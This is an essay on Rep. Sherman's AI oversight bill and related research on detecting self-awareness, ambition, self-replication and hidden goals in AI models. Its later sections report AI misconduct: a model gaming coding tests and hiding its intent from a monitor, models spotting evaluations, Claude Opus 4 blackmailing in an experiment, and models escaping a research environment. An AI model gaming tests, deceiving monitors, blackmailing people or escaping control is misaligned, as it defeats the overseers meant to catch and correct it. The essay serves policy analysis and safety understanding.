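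Sherman's wording leaves the amount of money unclear. If "we" meant the federal government, whose civilian agencies had requested about $1.8 billion for AI research that year, 10 percent was about $180 million. He had just been talking about private companies, so he may have meant the whole country, in which case it was billions. He had asked for 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget in 2003 and 1 or 2 percent of AI effort in 2019, but in 2026 his office asks for "a few million" dollars instead of a share. That would hire only a handful of people at the salaries leading AI companies pay.

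In an address at UCLA, published by his congressional office, Sherman described AI as a big box and proposed that researchers build a small box to sit on top of it. The small box would monitor the AI for self-awareness, ambition, survival instinct and self-direction, and would prevent them. He called his bill to fund this research the most important legislation he would ever introduce.

### The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act

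Sherman introduced the bill in 2026, shortly before the UCLA address of 14 June. According to his office, it would authorize federal research grants and create a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. The programme would look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, and self-replication in AI systems, as well as an AI "otherwise establishing its own goals and objectives". The last category is broad enough to include most of the others. Nate Soares advised on the bill.

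His office's page gives no bill number and names no cosponsors, and the bill does not appear to have advanced. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled by the law firm Steptoe, listed well over a hundred AI bills in August, most of which had got no further than introduction. The list is selective and omits Sherman's bill.

NIST is a sensible agency to run the programme. It already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish that centre in law. Sherman might have more success adding his five concerns to Obernolte's bill than promoting a separate one. He took a similar approach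 in 2003, when he amended the nanotechnology bill.

He tried the same tactic on 18 June, with two amendments to Rules Committee Print 119–33, which was almost certainly the annual defence authorization bill. Neither amendment names the bill, but one would add a section to title XV, where recent defence bills have put their cyberspace provisions, and the other would change page 1,082. The House passed the defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Steptoe. The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may vote on and rejects many, and it is not clear whether it allowed a vote on either of Sherman's.

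One amendment Sherman proposed was a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control the same five things. This is partly at odds with his bill page, which says that Silicon Valley billionaires have no interest in paying for such research and that government must undertake it. But the amendment is more realistic, since the companies have the models.

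The other amendment would have extended a legal definition to cover AI processes that "may possess" certain properties. These include signs of self-preservation and deception, which bring the amendment close to Russell's view, and the ability to threaten the continuity of government or the military chain of command. The drafting needs work, because a process would qualify by possibly having just one property on the list, and the list includes hacking, which many ordinary models can do to some extent. One item, "instrumental goal presentation", is presumably a slip for goal *preservation*, meaning that a system protects its current goals from change. A definition also does little by itself, because its effect depends on how the rest of the law uses the term.

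Other members introduced tougher bills that year. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would make developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Politico (2026) reported that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A second bipartisan bill, described in the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would have the NIST centre track the extent to which AI systems do AI research by themselves. The strictest was Senator Sanders's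 bill of 3 September, which would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until Congress sets safety rules and create a cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk. Sherman's bill, as his office describes it, would not restrict anyone, but the research it proposes could help officials decide when to use a kill switch and identify which machines are beyond human control and should be banned.

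### Whether anyone can measure self-awareness or ambition

Researchers can already test for something like self-awareness in Sherman's sense. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) tested 16 language models on more than 13,000 questions, including whether a model could recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a prompt came from a test or a real user. All the models did better than chance, but even the best scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. A good score shows that a model has information about itself and can use it, which is most of what Sherman's definition requires.

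His June amendment also mentions "self referencing consciousness", which is far harder to measure. It uses the phrase "indicator properties", which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used in a 2023 report on consciousness in AI. They start from scientific theories of human consciousness and work out what each would require of a machine, a method they developed further in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025). On one theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared workspace that broadcasts information to all of them, so researchers should look for such a workspace in the AI. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate for consciousness it is. They rely on a system's internal workings because a model that has learned from human writing can talk about its feelings whether or not it has any.

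The 2023 report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Its method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers and neuroscientists deny. The method therefore gives reasons to raise or lower one's estimate that a system is conscious, but not a result that NIST could certify. Consciousness is also not the most important concern here. Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off without any inner experience, so a test for consciousness would not flag it.

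Self-replication is easier to test for, because researchers can ask a model to do it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, published such tests in 2025 under the name RepliBench. The tests break replication into steps, such as renting computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's own files and setting up a new copy that keeps running. The models of early 2025 could do many of the steps but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks, and the institute judged that they posed no credible threat of replicating at that time. Models have become much more capable since. RepliBench measures only the ability to replicate, and Sherman is at least as worried about models wanting to.

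To monitor AI for ambition, researchers need to find out what a model is trying to achieve. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. (Marks is the employee who warned publicly of extinction the following year.) Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong. Three found the hidden objective, partly by examining the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

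This is encouraging for Sherman, but the researchers had planted the goal themselves and knew what a correct answer looked like. Nobody would know that for a goal that had arisen by accident. The successful teams also had access that companies don't normally give to outsiders. Sherman's office does not say that the NIST programme could demand such access, and without it NIST might fail as the fourth team did. By contrast, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, listed by Steptoe, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme that covers loss of control.

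### The small box and what it would see

Crude versions of the monitor Sherman proposes already exist. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to monitor a more capable one as it solved programming problems. The stronger model sometimes cheated by making a program pass its tests without doing the work, and it often wrote about this in its reasoning before acting. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read this reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions.

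The researchers also tried using the monitor to prevent cheating, by penalising the model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Sherman wants his small box both to monitor for ambition and to prevent it, but in this experiment using the monitor for prevention ruined its ability to detect cheating. A programme at NIST would probably have to keep some of its detectors out of training altogether so that they stay reliable.

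The experiment also worked partly because the stronger model was not trying very hard to fool the weaker one. The AI Sherman describes would be much more intelligent than people. It may learn to deceive a less intelligent monitor, while an equally intelligent monitor would itself need watching. Researchers hope to get around this by giving the monitor advantages, such as access to the other system's internal workings, but they do not know whether this will be enough against a superintelligence.

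His 2023 suggestion about AI that knows it is being watched was almost an afterthought, introduced with a "perhaps", but it has held up well. Such awareness is now one of the main difficulties in testing AI. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes a test in which the model told the examiner "I think you're testing me" and said it would prefer them both to be honest about it.

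The remark doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it was being tested. A model that treated every situation as a possible test would have no particular reason to behave worse in real use. The danger is a model that can distinguish tests from real use and behaves worse in real use. Anthropic's earlier blackmail experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when its output stated that the situation was real. Monitoring for this kind of awareness, as Sherman proposed, would at least help researchers identify which of their results to distrust.

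The small box would also cover only part of AI oversight. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Sherman's image mainly suggests monitoring, although research under his bill could help with all three.

### How much safety research there already is

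Sherman justifies the bill partly by saying, on his page about it, that "virtually nothing" is being done about truly catastrophic risks. He says that companies do little safety research, and that what they do concerns moderate harms such as loss of privacy.

This was not true in 2026. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. Governments also fund such work. Britain put an initial £100 million into the predecessor of its AI Security Institute, which calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and it funds outside research through the Alignment Project. To support his claim that companies do hardly any research on catastrophic risk, Sherman's page cites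 a plot to murder from an Anthropic experiment, which was itself research of that kind.

He is right about the proportions, however. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2020 the world spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI and billions on making AI more capable. Both figures have grown enormously since. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, a small number for a problem that the heads of leading AI companies have ranked with nuclear war.

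OpenAI's record supports Sherman's suspicion that companies will not spend enough on safety. In July 2023, less than three months after he proposed his 10 percent, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that share. Sherman could have made an equally good case for the bill by saying that the world spends very little on safety compared with capability, which nobody could reasonably have disputed.

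### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model

A research programme in the United States would not bind anyone in China. At UCLA, Sherman suggested that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, "might well be a model" for controlling both AI and genetic engineering. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections to show that they were not diverting material to bombs. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology. Sherman did not say which of these features he would copy.

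The treaty is appealing as a model mainly because it separates a technology's uses. It lets countries run reactors but not build bombs, just as Sherman would let them have AI tools but not self-aware or ambitious AI. That could make an agreement much easier to accept than a pause. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do.

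Inspecting AI for self-awareness and ambition would be difficult. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, and a bomb requires a known minimum amount. But nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a self-aware, ambitious AI, and the same data centre can train AI with or without these traits. Inspectors could count advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, but this would limit the size of AI systems rather than their ambition. To detect the traits that concern Sherman, inspectors would need the tests that his bill is meant to develop.

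He would also have to drop the exception for the five nuclear powers. Sherman wants intelligence to remain "a human monopoly", and an AI creature would threaten that monopoly whichever country built it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match in this respect, since it bans biological weapons for every member. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it.
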